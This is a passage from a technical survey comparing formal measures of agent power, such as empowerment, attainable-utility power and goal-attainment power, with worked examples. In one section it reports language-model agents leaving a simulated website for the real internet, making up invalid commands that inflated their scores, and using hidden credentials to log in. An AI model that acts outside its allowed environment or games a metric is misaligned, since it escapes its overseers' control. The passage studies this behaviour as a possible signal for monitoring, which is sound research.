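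The counterfactuals in empowerment range over the agent's own possible actions. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the probabilities of observations given actions as fixed, while the distribution over actions varies. The transition function therefore stays fixed, and so does the behaviour of any other agents that the modeller has built into it. The maximisation determines how the actions are weighted, so the modeller doesn't have to.

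The resulting weights don't predict what the agent will do. Ben's 1 bit comes from a distribution in which he opens the door half the time, although he never touches the handle. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state". Even an agent that seeks empowerment needn't follow it. In an experiment in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), such an agent uses the distribution only to compute the empowerment of each state it could enter next, then moves to the state with the highest value. However, *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) describes an agent that does use the information-maximising distribution as its policy.

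### One different action among a hundred

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates why the maximisation matters with an agent that has 100 actions. Actions 1 to 99 all lead to one state, and action 100 leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which matches the two available outcomes.

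The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for finding the capacity, starts with equal weights on all actions and repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose outcomes differ most from the current mixture of outcomes. This example needs only one round. Under equal weights, the outcome of action 100 has probability 0.01, so the algorithm multiplies that action's weight by 100. The other outcome has probability 0.99, so it multiplies the remaining weights by 1/0.99. After rescaling, action 100 has half the weight and the other 99 actions share the rest.

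Uniform choice does even worse over longer horizons. Suppose a climber on a ledge can hold on or let go at each step. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and she falls in 31 of them. Uniform choice gives about 0.2 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because she can choose either outcome. Jung and colleagues compute a three-state example with the same pattern. From one state, the effective number of outcomes under uniform choice falls from 2 after one step to 1.14 after five, while under the maximising distribution it stays at 2.

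Duplicate actions therefore can't distort the score, which is convenient because modellers usually give the agent the same actions everywhere and treat walking into a wall as staying put. But maximising also means that the score is calculated as if the agent knew what each action does, which it may not. With the four-digit keypad on her door, Ann has an empowerment of 1 bit, the same as Ben, whereas choosing codes uniformly would give about 0.0015 bits. Like the 100 actions, her keypad has many actions with one outcome and a single action with another, and the transition function doesn't show whether she knows which action that is.

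Salge and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing an agent's actual empowerment from the approximation it would compute with its own model of the world. As far as Ann knows, every code has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of opening the door, so her approximation is close to 0. As with optimal value, the modeller must decide whether the measure should cover what the agent could do or only what it could knowingly do.

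### Horizon

Changing the horizon can reverse a ranking of states. Suppose state X is a lobby where the agent must immediately take one of four exits, each leading to a room it can't leave. State Y is the start of a path that forks in two at every step and whose branches never meet.

| Steps | X: outcomes | X: empowerment | Y: outcomes | Y: empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
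| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 2 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 16 | 4 bits |

X offers more distinguishable outcomes after one step, the two tie after two steps, and Y offers more from then on. An agent that must reach a useful state in one step should prefer X, but an agent with more time will usually have more options at Y.

In the first published example of empowerment, which Salge and colleagues reproduce, an agent in a 10-by-10 maze can move in four directions or stay put. Its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in cells where it can reach 11 cells to 5.52 bits where it can reach 46. With a one-step horizon, only adjacent walls matter, so an agent in a closet whose walls are one step away can score as high as an agent in an open field. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, about 6.6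 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes between positions.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, call the horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment and show that the environment itself can sometimes suggest a value for it. They study linear systems with random noise and a limit on the total power of the control signal. In their example, the capacity stops growing as the horizon lengthens because the effects of old inputs gradually fade, just as last week's heating has almost no effect on a room's temperature today. But many important actions have effects that don't fade, and an agent that locks itself in a dead end will still be there however long the horizon is.

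### Sensor and feedback

Klyubin and his co-authors also showed how much empowerment depends on the agent's sensor. They put a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could perceive it. When the agent can do both, its empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. When it can push the box but not perceive it, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though it can still change the world in exactly the same ways. An immovable box lowers empowerment nearby by blocking the way, whether or not the agent can perceive it.

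Requiring perception makes sense if empowerment is meant to guide an animal or robot, which can't act on differences it can't detect. It makes less sense in a measure of power. A blindfolded man who controls a dam's floodgate has a great deal of power over the valley below, even if he never learns what happened to it. A modeller can count him as powerful by calculating empowerment from the state of the world instead of his sensor readings.

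The choice of sensor also determines which differences count as outcomes. The prisoner with nine spots in the cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, while an agent with two open rooms has 1 bit. If the sensor registers only which room someone is in, the prisoner's empowerment falls back to 0. Salge and colleagues also consider a sensor that records every action the agent has taken. Every sequence of actions then counts as a different outcome, so an agent with five actions has an empowerment of about 11.6 bits over five steps in any state, even in a sealed room.

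A modeller also has to decide whether the agent fixes its actions in advance or adjusts them as it goes. Suppose a hotel has two lifts, one going to the roof and the other to the basement. A coin toss decides each evening which is which, and a sign in the lobby shows the result. A guest who picks a lift before seeing the sign has a 50% chance of reaching the roof, whichever she picks. If the sensor registers only where she ends up, her empowerment is 0. A guest who reads the sign first can choose her destination, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

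Salge and colleagues call these two versions *open-loop* and *closed-loop* empowerment. Most of the work they survey uses the open-loop version, which is easier to compute, and they expect the difference to be small in most settings. That seems doubtful for agents such as people, who constantly react to what they see. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version in which the outcome is the whole sequence of states, not just the final one. It sums the information that the actions so far provide about the next state at each step, given the states so far. The result is at least as high as open-loop empowerment over the same horizon, because an agent that can react can also choose not to, and the sequence includes the final state.

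### Reliable influence and useful influence

Empowerment measures the influence an agent has despite noise. If a switch gives the wrong one of two outcomes 10% of the time, its capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If it gives the wrong outcome 50% of the time, its capacity falls to 0. Noise also lowers measures of power that average over goals, but empowerment can be calculated without specifying which outcome the agent wants.

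For the same reason, empowerment doesn't measure whether the influence is useful. A prisoner who can arrange five pebbles in 32 visible patterns has 5 bits of empowerment, while Ben, who can leave, has 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, using a board of toggles that serve none of a person's goals.

Researchers who use empowerment reply that influence and usefulness often go together. In a standard test problem, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Jung and colleagues found that the taxi's three-step empowerment was higher around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination. These are the places the taxi needs to visit, although nobody had told the program about the task. Empowerment is higher there because the taxi can also pick up or drop off a passenger.

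This is good evidence that empowerment can find useful states, but whether it does depends on the environment. The taxi can influence few things apart from the passenger. If it also had a radio with 1,000 stations, and the state recorded the station, the taxi's empowerment would be high everywhere and the passenger would barely affect it. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a program that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that happens to lie in a state with few options.

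### The cases against empowerment in the power-seeking paper

Turner and colleagues compare their measure with empowerment in an appendix and argue that empowerment gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case. They also object that its horizon is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate.

In one of their environments, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles as the horizon grows. The same happens with a shuttle bus that starts at a depot and must move at every step. From the depot it can go to either of two stops, and from either stop it can only return to the depot. Its empowerment is 1 bit after an odd number of steps, when it can be at either stop, and 0 bits after an even number, when it must be at the depot.

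They also give an example of two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one allows more control over the route. Suppose two travellers each have lunch in one of two towns and then spend the rest of their holiday in one of two hotels. The *tied* traveller's choice of town determines her hotel, because each town has a road to only one hotel. The *free* traveller can reach either hotel from either town. After one step, both travellers have a choice of two towns, and after two or more steps, both have a choice of two hotels. Each therefore has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, but only the free traveller can choose any combination of town and hotel.

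A discounted average over all horizons solves the shuttle's problem, but a single longer horizon doesn't. If the score at horizon $n$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{n-1}$, the shuttle's average is $1/(1+\gamma)$, which approaches 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This average requires choosing a discount rate, and it still can't separate the travellers, because their scores are equal at every horizon.

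Changing the sensor to record the whole route distinguishes the two travellers, because the tied traveller can select two routes (1 bit) and the free traveller four (2 bits). Turner and colleagues themselves suggest a fix of this kind, but also require the agent to follow a *stationary* policy, which takes the same action every time the agent is in the same state. The table shows empowerment in bits under these versions for the travellers, the shuttle and the three rooms used earlier to illustrate attainable-utility power.

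| Starting state | Final state, 3 steps | Final state, 4 steps | Route, 4 steps | Route, 4 steps, stationary policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle depot | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Balcony room | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Open rooms | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.58 |
| Tied traveller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free traveller | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Counting final states gives the balcony room and the open rooms the same empowerment at every horizon, even though an agent on the balcony always has to come back in. Counting routes gives them different values, but an agent in the open rooms then gains a bit with every extra step because it can pace back and forth in more patterns. If the agent is restricted to stationary policies, it has only three routes: stay, move and stay, or alternate.

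With stationary policies, empowerment ranks the dead end, shuttle, balcony room and open rooms in the same order as attainable-utility power with uniform, independent rewards, and the shuttle and balcony room tie under both measures. The objections therefore hold against empowerment that counts only final states at a fixed horizon, but not against channel capacity in general. Turner and colleagues accept that such a repair may work, but prefer their own measure because it already uses optimal value. A modeller who wants to leave goals out can use empowerment with stationary policies, as long as the states don't include thousands of distinctions that nobody cares about.

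### What estimators actually measure

An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten. Jung and colleagues' version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm compares every sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says this is too much computation for a robot to do while it is operating. Practical estimators therefore use shortcuts, some of which change the range of cases the measure covers.

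One shortcut, which Salge and colleagues call *impoverished empowerment*, keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where they end. It may therefore miss options that can be reached only after an unpromising start.

Another approach is to learn the transition function from experience. Jung and colleagues do this for continuous systems such as a swinging pendulum, so their scores reflect the learned model's predictions, which may differ from what the agent could actually do. When they simulate a system without randomness, they have to add a little noise, because otherwise almost every action would lead to a slightly different state and every position would get the maximum score. The amount of noise effectively determines how different two outcomes must be to count as distinct.

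The largest change is to replace the maximising distribution with the agent's own policy. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for language-model agents that act by writing text, for example to browse websites. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between the agent's current action and a state a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely, averaged over the states the agent visits.

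Ben never touches the handle, so his effective empowerment is 0, the same as Ann's. If he left on one evening in ten, his one-step score would be about 0.47 bits. The measure therefore leaves out power that an agent has but doesn't use. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state scores 0, however much it could do. Song and colleagues obtain varied behaviour by giving their agents many different tasks. The tasks are not an input to their estimator, but they affect which actions the agents take, so in practice the estimates still depend on a range of goals.

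Whether this matters depends on how closely capacity matches the information that goal-directed behaviour produces. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, five possible outcomes and eight actions. They modelled a person who always takes the best action for whichever outcome she wants. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and the information from her actions averaged 0.497 bits. But the state with the highest capacity also had the most information from her actions in only 57.8% of the environments.

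Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment from text, where they can't simply count states because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same one. They convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then train a neural network to estimate how much knowing the agent's action, in addition to its current observation, improves predictions of a later observation. In two simple games where they could also compute the true values, the estimates ranked states in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

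They then tested whether effective empowerment tracks success at tasks. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it correlated strongly with reward in three of four domains (0.83 to 0.94). In the fourth, a shopping site, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks also required reasoning about prices. When they pooled all the WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39.

The measure can give high scores to actions that influence what happens next without being useful. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. It reached many different pages and got a fairly high score while failing the tasks. In a retail customer service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands that each produced a different error message.

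The same indifference to goals could help with monitoring. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates are rough. Logging in earned no reward, but it gave the agent access to much more of the site, and the estimator detected the difference without a list of actions to watch for.

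## Counting the goals a limited agent would attain

In their standard forms, attainable-utility power and empowerment both count the effects of an agent's best actions, even if the agent has no way of finding those actions. Suppose Clara stands in front of a safe with a million possible codes. She doesn't know the right one, and one wrong code locks the safe for good. As with the keypad on Ann's door, some policy enters the right code on the first try, so Clara's optimal value for opening the safe is the same as the owner's, even though her actual chance of opening it is one in a million.

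Suppose a goal scores 1 if the person attains it and 0 if not, and that opening the safe and leaving it shut have equal weight. Under optimal play, Clara and the owner both average 1. Under the policies they would really follow, the owner still averages 1, but Clara averages 0.5000005, nearly all of it from leaving the safe shut.

### The best policy the agent knows

Turner and colleagues, who noticed the same problem with lottery tickets, offer a repair in an appendix. They add a function, *pol*, that picks out the best policy the agent knows for each goal and discount rate. For $\gamma$ below 1, the revised measure is

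$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\ \mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that the agent's first action leads to, and $V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}$ is the value of following the known policy from there. The average runs over reward functions, first actions and next states. If *pol* always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary attainable-utility power.

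Their example is an environment with an astronomical number of actions. At the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that experiments at random will soon learn to reach the first, second and fifth states, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. The table shows the power of a fully patient agent if each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1.

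| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| All but the two rare actions | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Everything | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

An agent that doesn't know the rare actions has more power on the left, where it can choose between two final states, than on the right, where every action it knows leads to the same one. The ranking reverses if we assume the agent plays optimally. The table also shows that an agent can gain power while nothing around it changes. Clara, for example, can open the safe if she remembers the code the owner once told her.

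The appendix doesn't explain how to find out which policies an agent knows, so the modeller has to supply *pol*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes limited agents more simply, by bounding how much more often they fail than an optimal agent would. But a single bound for all goals describes Clara poorly, because she might almost always boil an egg successfully but almost never open the safe. A bound loose enough to allow for the safe would also allow her to ruin nearly every egg.

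### The chance of attaining one goal

Heitzig and Potham build the person's limits into their measure, goal-attainment power, from the start. They designed it for an AI system that would try to preserve and increase people's power without guessing what those people want. A goal $g$ is a set of states, and a person's *capability* for that goal in state $s$ is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

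The last line averages over the possible next states $s'$, assuming the person acts as she would if $g$ were her goal. Capability is therefore the probability that she would reach $g$, discounted for each step she takes to get there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Ben has a capability of 1 for being inside, because he already is, and 0.9 for being outside, which takes him one step. If a porter opens Ann's door with probability 1/2 at each try, and she has plenty of time, her capability $c$ for being outside satisfies $c = 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5c)$, so $c$ is about 0.82.

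The calculation stops as soon as the person reaches the goal. Ben therefore attains "inside" immediately, even if someone throws him out a moment later. Staying inside all evening is a different goal, and it can be defined as a set of states only if the states record what has happened so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this complication by defining a goal as a set of trajectories, which are whole sequences of states. The discount then depends on how long events take to guarantee the goal. Someone who wants to eat an apple after finishing her coffee can be sure of success halfway through the afternoon, but someone who wants never to enter a certain room can't be sure until the period ends.

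Heitzig and Potham argue for this definition from six axioms. Capability must depend only on how likely each course of events is. It must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 exactly when she has already reached it. Otherwise it must depend only on the distribution of her capabilities at the next step, and it must rise continuously as they do. The final axiom is an independence condition. If two situations have the same chance of leading to some next state, the person's capability in that state must not affect which situation ranks higher. These axioms, together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard foundation for expected utility, imply that capability is some increasing function of an average of transformed future capabilities.

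The axioms don't determine which transformation to use. Taking the square root of the average squared future capability would also satisfy them, and would give an even chance of success a value of about 0.71 before discounting. Heitzig and Potham use the plain average, which they call a pragmatic choice of the simplest form. Its main advantage is that capability can then be read as a discounted probability.

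### Slips and ignorance

To calculate a capability, a modeller needs to know how a person with a given goal would behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes a mixture of habit and imperfect deliberation:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \nu\,\pi^0(a \mid s,g) + (1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,g,b)}}$$

With probability $\nu$, the person follows a default policy $\pi^0$, which can include social norms. Otherwise she chooses by a *softmax* rule, which favours actions with a higher estimated value $Q$ but sometimes picks worse ones. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the action with the highest estimated value. If one of two actions attains her goal for certain and the other never does, a person with $\beta = 3$ picks the right one about 95% of the time under this rule.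 The value of $\beta$ can vary by state, so the model can allow for someone who is tired or in a hurry. $Q$ also depends on what she expects other people to do.

When the measure allows for mistakes, safeguards can increase a person's measured capability. Heitzig and Potham consider a machine that does either A or B, and a person who presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If the machine obeys immediately and each step multiplies her capability by 0.99, her capability for either result is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when she doesn't, her capability rises to 0.964. Asking her to confirm twice reduces it to 0.958, because she has more chances to press the wrong button while confirming a correct order. If the measure assumed she made no mistakes, every confirmation would lower her capability by adding a step.

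But the softmax rule models slips rather than ignorance. It calculates $Q$ from the true transition function, so it treats the person as knowing which code opens the safe but sometimes pressing the wrong keys. With $\beta = 20$, it gives Clara a 99.8% chance of opening a safe whose code she has never seen. Even with $\beta = 3$, her chance is about 20 times what it would be if she guessed. The modeller has to represent her ignorance in some other way, for instance by making her default policy a uniform guess and giving it all the weight. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure allows this because it accepts any rule for how behaviour depends on goals. But, like *pol*, that rule must be supplied, and the measure scores Clara correctly only if the rule represents what she knows accurately.

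### From capabilities to a score

Goal-attainment power combines a person's capabilities for all the goals on a list, $\mathcal{G}$, into one number:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The subscript $h$ stands for the person and distinguishes this quantity from mutual information. The exponent $\zeta$ controls how much the measure favours reliable success. If we ignore discounting and the only goals are opening the safe and leaving it shut, the owner has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Clara has $\log_2(1 + 0.000001^\zeta)$ bits, which is practically 0.

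Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms:

- Four of them make the score depend on a sum, with the same function applied to each capability. The score must ignore which goal is which, and it must rise continuously with each capability. A goal for which the person is equally capable in two states must not affect how those states rank, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing.
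- The reliability axiom says that moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Capabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 must therefore score higher than 0.6 and 0.4, so the function has to curve upwards.
- Delaying all goals equally must never reverse a ranking. The only functions that satisfy this as well are multiples of $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta$ greater than 1.
- Power must add up across independent activities. A rider who can pick any of four floors and any of eight radio stations has 32 combinations to choose from, and her 5 bits should be the sum of 2 for the lift and 3 for the radio. This requires a logarithm.

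The four-floor lifts show the effect of $\zeta$. In the faulty lift, each button leads with equal probability to its own floor or the next one, so the rider can reach any floor with probability 1/2. In the table, each floor is a goal, there is no discounting, and the rider's starting place is not listed. The two-floor lift is a working lift in a smaller building.

| | Chance of each goal | Power, $\zeta = 1$ | Power, $\zeta = 2$ | Empowerment |
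|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working lift | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-floor lift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty lift | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disconnected lift | 1/4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With $\zeta = 1$, four outcomes at even odds count as much as two certain ones. With $\zeta = 2$, each of the four counts as a quarter of a certain outcome, so together they count as one, and the rider in the faulty lift has 0 bits. The argument for setting $\zeta$ above 1 is that people can plan around an outcome they can rely on.

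A measure of power can favor reliability too strongly. Suppose a switch gives a person whichever of two outcomes she wants 70% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, her power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.49)$, or about −0.03 bits. If the switch jams and always gives the first outcome, the sum becomes $1 + 0$ and her power rises to 0 bits, although she no longer has any influence. Every exponent above 1 has this effect for some switches that work more than half the time, and at $\zeta = 2$ it occurs for switches that work less than about 71% of the time.

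The exponent also determines whether a person can have too many options. Heitzig and Potham consider a softmax chooser with $k$ options, each of which attains a different goal. Her power is greatest at about

$$k = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has 19 dishes and gives her 2.40 bits. A menu of four gives her 1.60 bits. A menu of 100 gives her only 1.51, because with that many dishes she orders the one she wants 17% of the time. Her empowerment rises from 2 bits with four dishes to 6.64 with 100, because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

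This apparently sensible warning against overwhelming people with options depends on two assumptions. One is the value of $\zeta$, since with $\zeta = 1$ her power would keep rising as the menu grew, however often she chose the wrong dish. The other is the softmax rule, which treats every extra option as another chance to make a mistake. Many people who want soup will find it on a long menu, especially an alphabetical one. The rule even counts duplicate actions. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the same state, a person who wants the state reached by the remaining action has only a 17% chance of choosing that action, whereas duplicates have no effect on empowerment.

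### Choosing the list of goals

A capability requires a goal, so the score depends on which goals are listed. If the riders in the faulty lift care only about whether they end up on the lower two floors or the upper two, they can reliably get either, and their power is 1 bit for any $\zeta$. With the four separate floors as goals and $\zeta = 2$, their power is 0 bits. With all six goals listed, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

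Heitzig and Potham's coverage axiom requires every state to belong to at least one goal. This rules out few lists of goals and doesn't by itself guarantee variety. A list whose only goal is "anything at all" satisfies it, and everyone then has a power of exactly 0 bits. The axiom does ensure that a person's power can't be negative, because she has always attained a goal that includes her present state.

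This weakens the case for $\zeta = 2$. The axioms only require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham's main reason for choosing 2 is symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes has a power of $\log_2 k$. Someone for whom each outcome happens with probability $1/k$, whatever she does, has a power of $-\log_2 k$ if and only if $\zeta = 2$. They interpret this as the person having all the power in the first case and nature having it in the second. But the second score is negative, which the coverage axiom forbids. If we add the lobby, where the lift's riders start, to the list, as the axiom requires, the scores at $\zeta = 2$ for the working, faulty and disconnected lifts change from 2, 0 and −2 to 2.32, 1 and 0.32, and are no longer symmetric. Heitzig and Potham also give two reasons of convenience, that $\zeta = 2$ simplifies the formula for the link to empowerment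 and that it is related to a known kind of entropy.

The neutrality axiom, under which it makes no difference which goal is which, is more contentious. Suppose one patient can choose between two treatments that would cure her in different ways, and another can choose among four that would harm her in different ways. If each result counts as one goal, the first patient has 1 bit of power and the second has 2. One could reasonably object that the first patient has more power, because being able to choose one's injury is worth little.

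Heitzig and Potham accept neutrality between goals because the alternatives require more of the AI system. It would have to learn what each person wants, which they doubt it can do, or work from a list of valuable capabilities, which is hard to compile. Their approach needs only a list of things that people *might* want, which they hope to extract from language models. But the weight given to each kind of goal still depends on how finely the list divides it. Someone who divides "cured" into five degrees of recovery gives health five times as much weight without having to state that health matters more.

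They acknowledge that splitting some goals more finely than others can distort the score, and that someone could do this on purpose. They suggest treating every state as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* had already objected to a similar proposal because such goals are too specific in complex settings and work poorly when the modeller describes the world in more detail. That objection still seems right. A prisoner whose cell is modelled as nine states would have nine attainable goals, so the score would still depend on how the modeller divides the world into states.

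They also suggest weighting the goals by the AI system's changing beliefs about what the person wants. This would deal with the case of the patients, since hardly anyone wants to be harmed. But as the system becomes more confident, it gets closer to counting only the person's actual goal. If it is sure that Ann wants to stay in her room, her locked door doesn't reduce her measured power.

### Between attainment and empowerment

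Goal-attainment power and empowerment are both in bits, and they agree about the working lift, so it is natural to ask whether one could stand in for the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory that follows. It measures how much an observer who watches what happens could learn about what she was trying to do. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

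$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the trajectory and $A$ is the person's sequence of actions. From left to right, the quantities are (1) a lower bound calculated from goal-attainment power, (2) goal revelation, (3) the information that her actions provide about successive states, and (4) closed-loop empowerment, where she can react to what she sees.

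The lower bound comes from a guessing game. Suppose a person has one of $N$ equally likely goals, and no trajectory satisfies two of them. An observer watches what happens and guesses that she wanted whichever goal she attained. The better she is at attaining her goals, the more often the observer is right, and the error rate is at most $e = 1 - 2^{I_h(s)}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a minimum amount of information:

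$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h_2(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h_2(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. If $e$ is no better than random guessing, $B$ is 0. With two goals, a 90% chance of attaining either and $\zeta = 1$, the error rate is at most 10% and $B$ is about 0.53 bits.

The other two inequalities are easier to see. A person's goal can affect events only through her actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about her goal than her actions contribute to the trajectory. Empowerment is the maximum of that contribution over every way of acting, including the way she actually acts, so it can't be less than what her actual actions contribute.

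High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but the reverse doesn't hold. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has three steps, four rooms she might want to enter and a board of seven switches. An assistant can either connect the switches and block the doors, or open the doors and disconnect the switches. With the switches connected, she has eight distinguishable actions at each step, because she can flip any one switch or do nothing. She can produce $8^3 = 512$ different trajectories, so her empowerment is 9 bits, although she can't enter any of the rooms. With the doors open, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps or stay where she is. That makes 13 trajectories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits, although she can attain every goal for certain.

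An assistant that maximised her empowerment would connect the switches. One that maximised goal revelation would open the doors, because her trajectory would then reveal her goal completely (2 bits of information). If the switches were connected instead, her trajectory would reveal nothing about her goal.

But goal revelation doesn't measure whether a person attains her goal. Suppose an interface gives her whichever of two results she wants 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on her goal. The trajectory reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If the results are then swapped, so that she gets the one she didn't want whenever the interface works, the trajectory still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal. But she never attains it, so her capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0, and so does the lower bound. This assumes that she keeps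 pressing the same buttons, whereas someone whose hot and cold taps were swapped would adjust within a day or so, and her capabilities would recover. A model of her behaviour that leaves out learning therefore gives a capability of 0, which is correct for the first morning but misleading for the month.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both of these examples to make the measures disagree. Their simulation tests how often the measures disagree in 1,000 random environments. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Goal revelation is the same here as the information from the person's actions, which agreed with empowerment on the best state in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation agreed with the lower bound, which averaged 0.274 bits, on the best state in only 41.8%. The lower bound ranks these states in the same order as goal-attainment power, so goal revelation and goal-attainment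 power also agreed on the best state in 41.8% of the environments.

This level of agreement is well above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. When the lower bound and goal revelation disagreed, the difference was usually small, and the state with the highest lower bound was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the measures agreed less in larger environments. The rank correlation between the lower bound and goal revelation fell from 0.69 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.56 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

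The simulation's design favours agreement in other ways too. Every outcome is one of the person's goals, so there are no useless switches, and no interface swaps her results. Each environment lasts one step, and the exponent is 1, which the reliability axiom rules out. The theorem is also restricted to a finite period in which everyone can see the state, and it drops the coverage axiom, because a goal that the person has attained before she acts would provide no evidence of what she wants. The lower bound also requires that no trajectory satisfy two goals, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another bound that corrects for chance success and allows goals to overlap.

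The simulation's biggest gap, for a measure meant to allow for human limits, is that the simulated person always takes the best action for her goal. The simulation therefore can't show how often slips or ignorance would change which state ranks highest. In the menu example, slips alone were enough to rank a menu of four dishes above one of 100.

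## Averaging over environments

Goal-attainment power accounts for people's mistakes and ignorance, but like attainable-utility power and empowerment, it scores a state within one environment with one transition function. A person can score well on all three measures and still depend entirely on that environment staying the same, like the flyer who relies on a single airline. To measure how robust a person's power is to changes in the environment, a modeller needs a list of environments and a rule for combining the scores from each.

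### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose a firm compares two repair robots in a factory, on a farm and in a hospital. The specialist completes every job in the factory and none elsewhere. The generalist completes 40% of the jobs in each place. For a finite list of tasks like this, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a weighted sum:

$$I(\pi) = \sum_i w_i P_i(\pi)$$

where $P_i(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ on task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that task.

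| | Factory | Farm | Hospital | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

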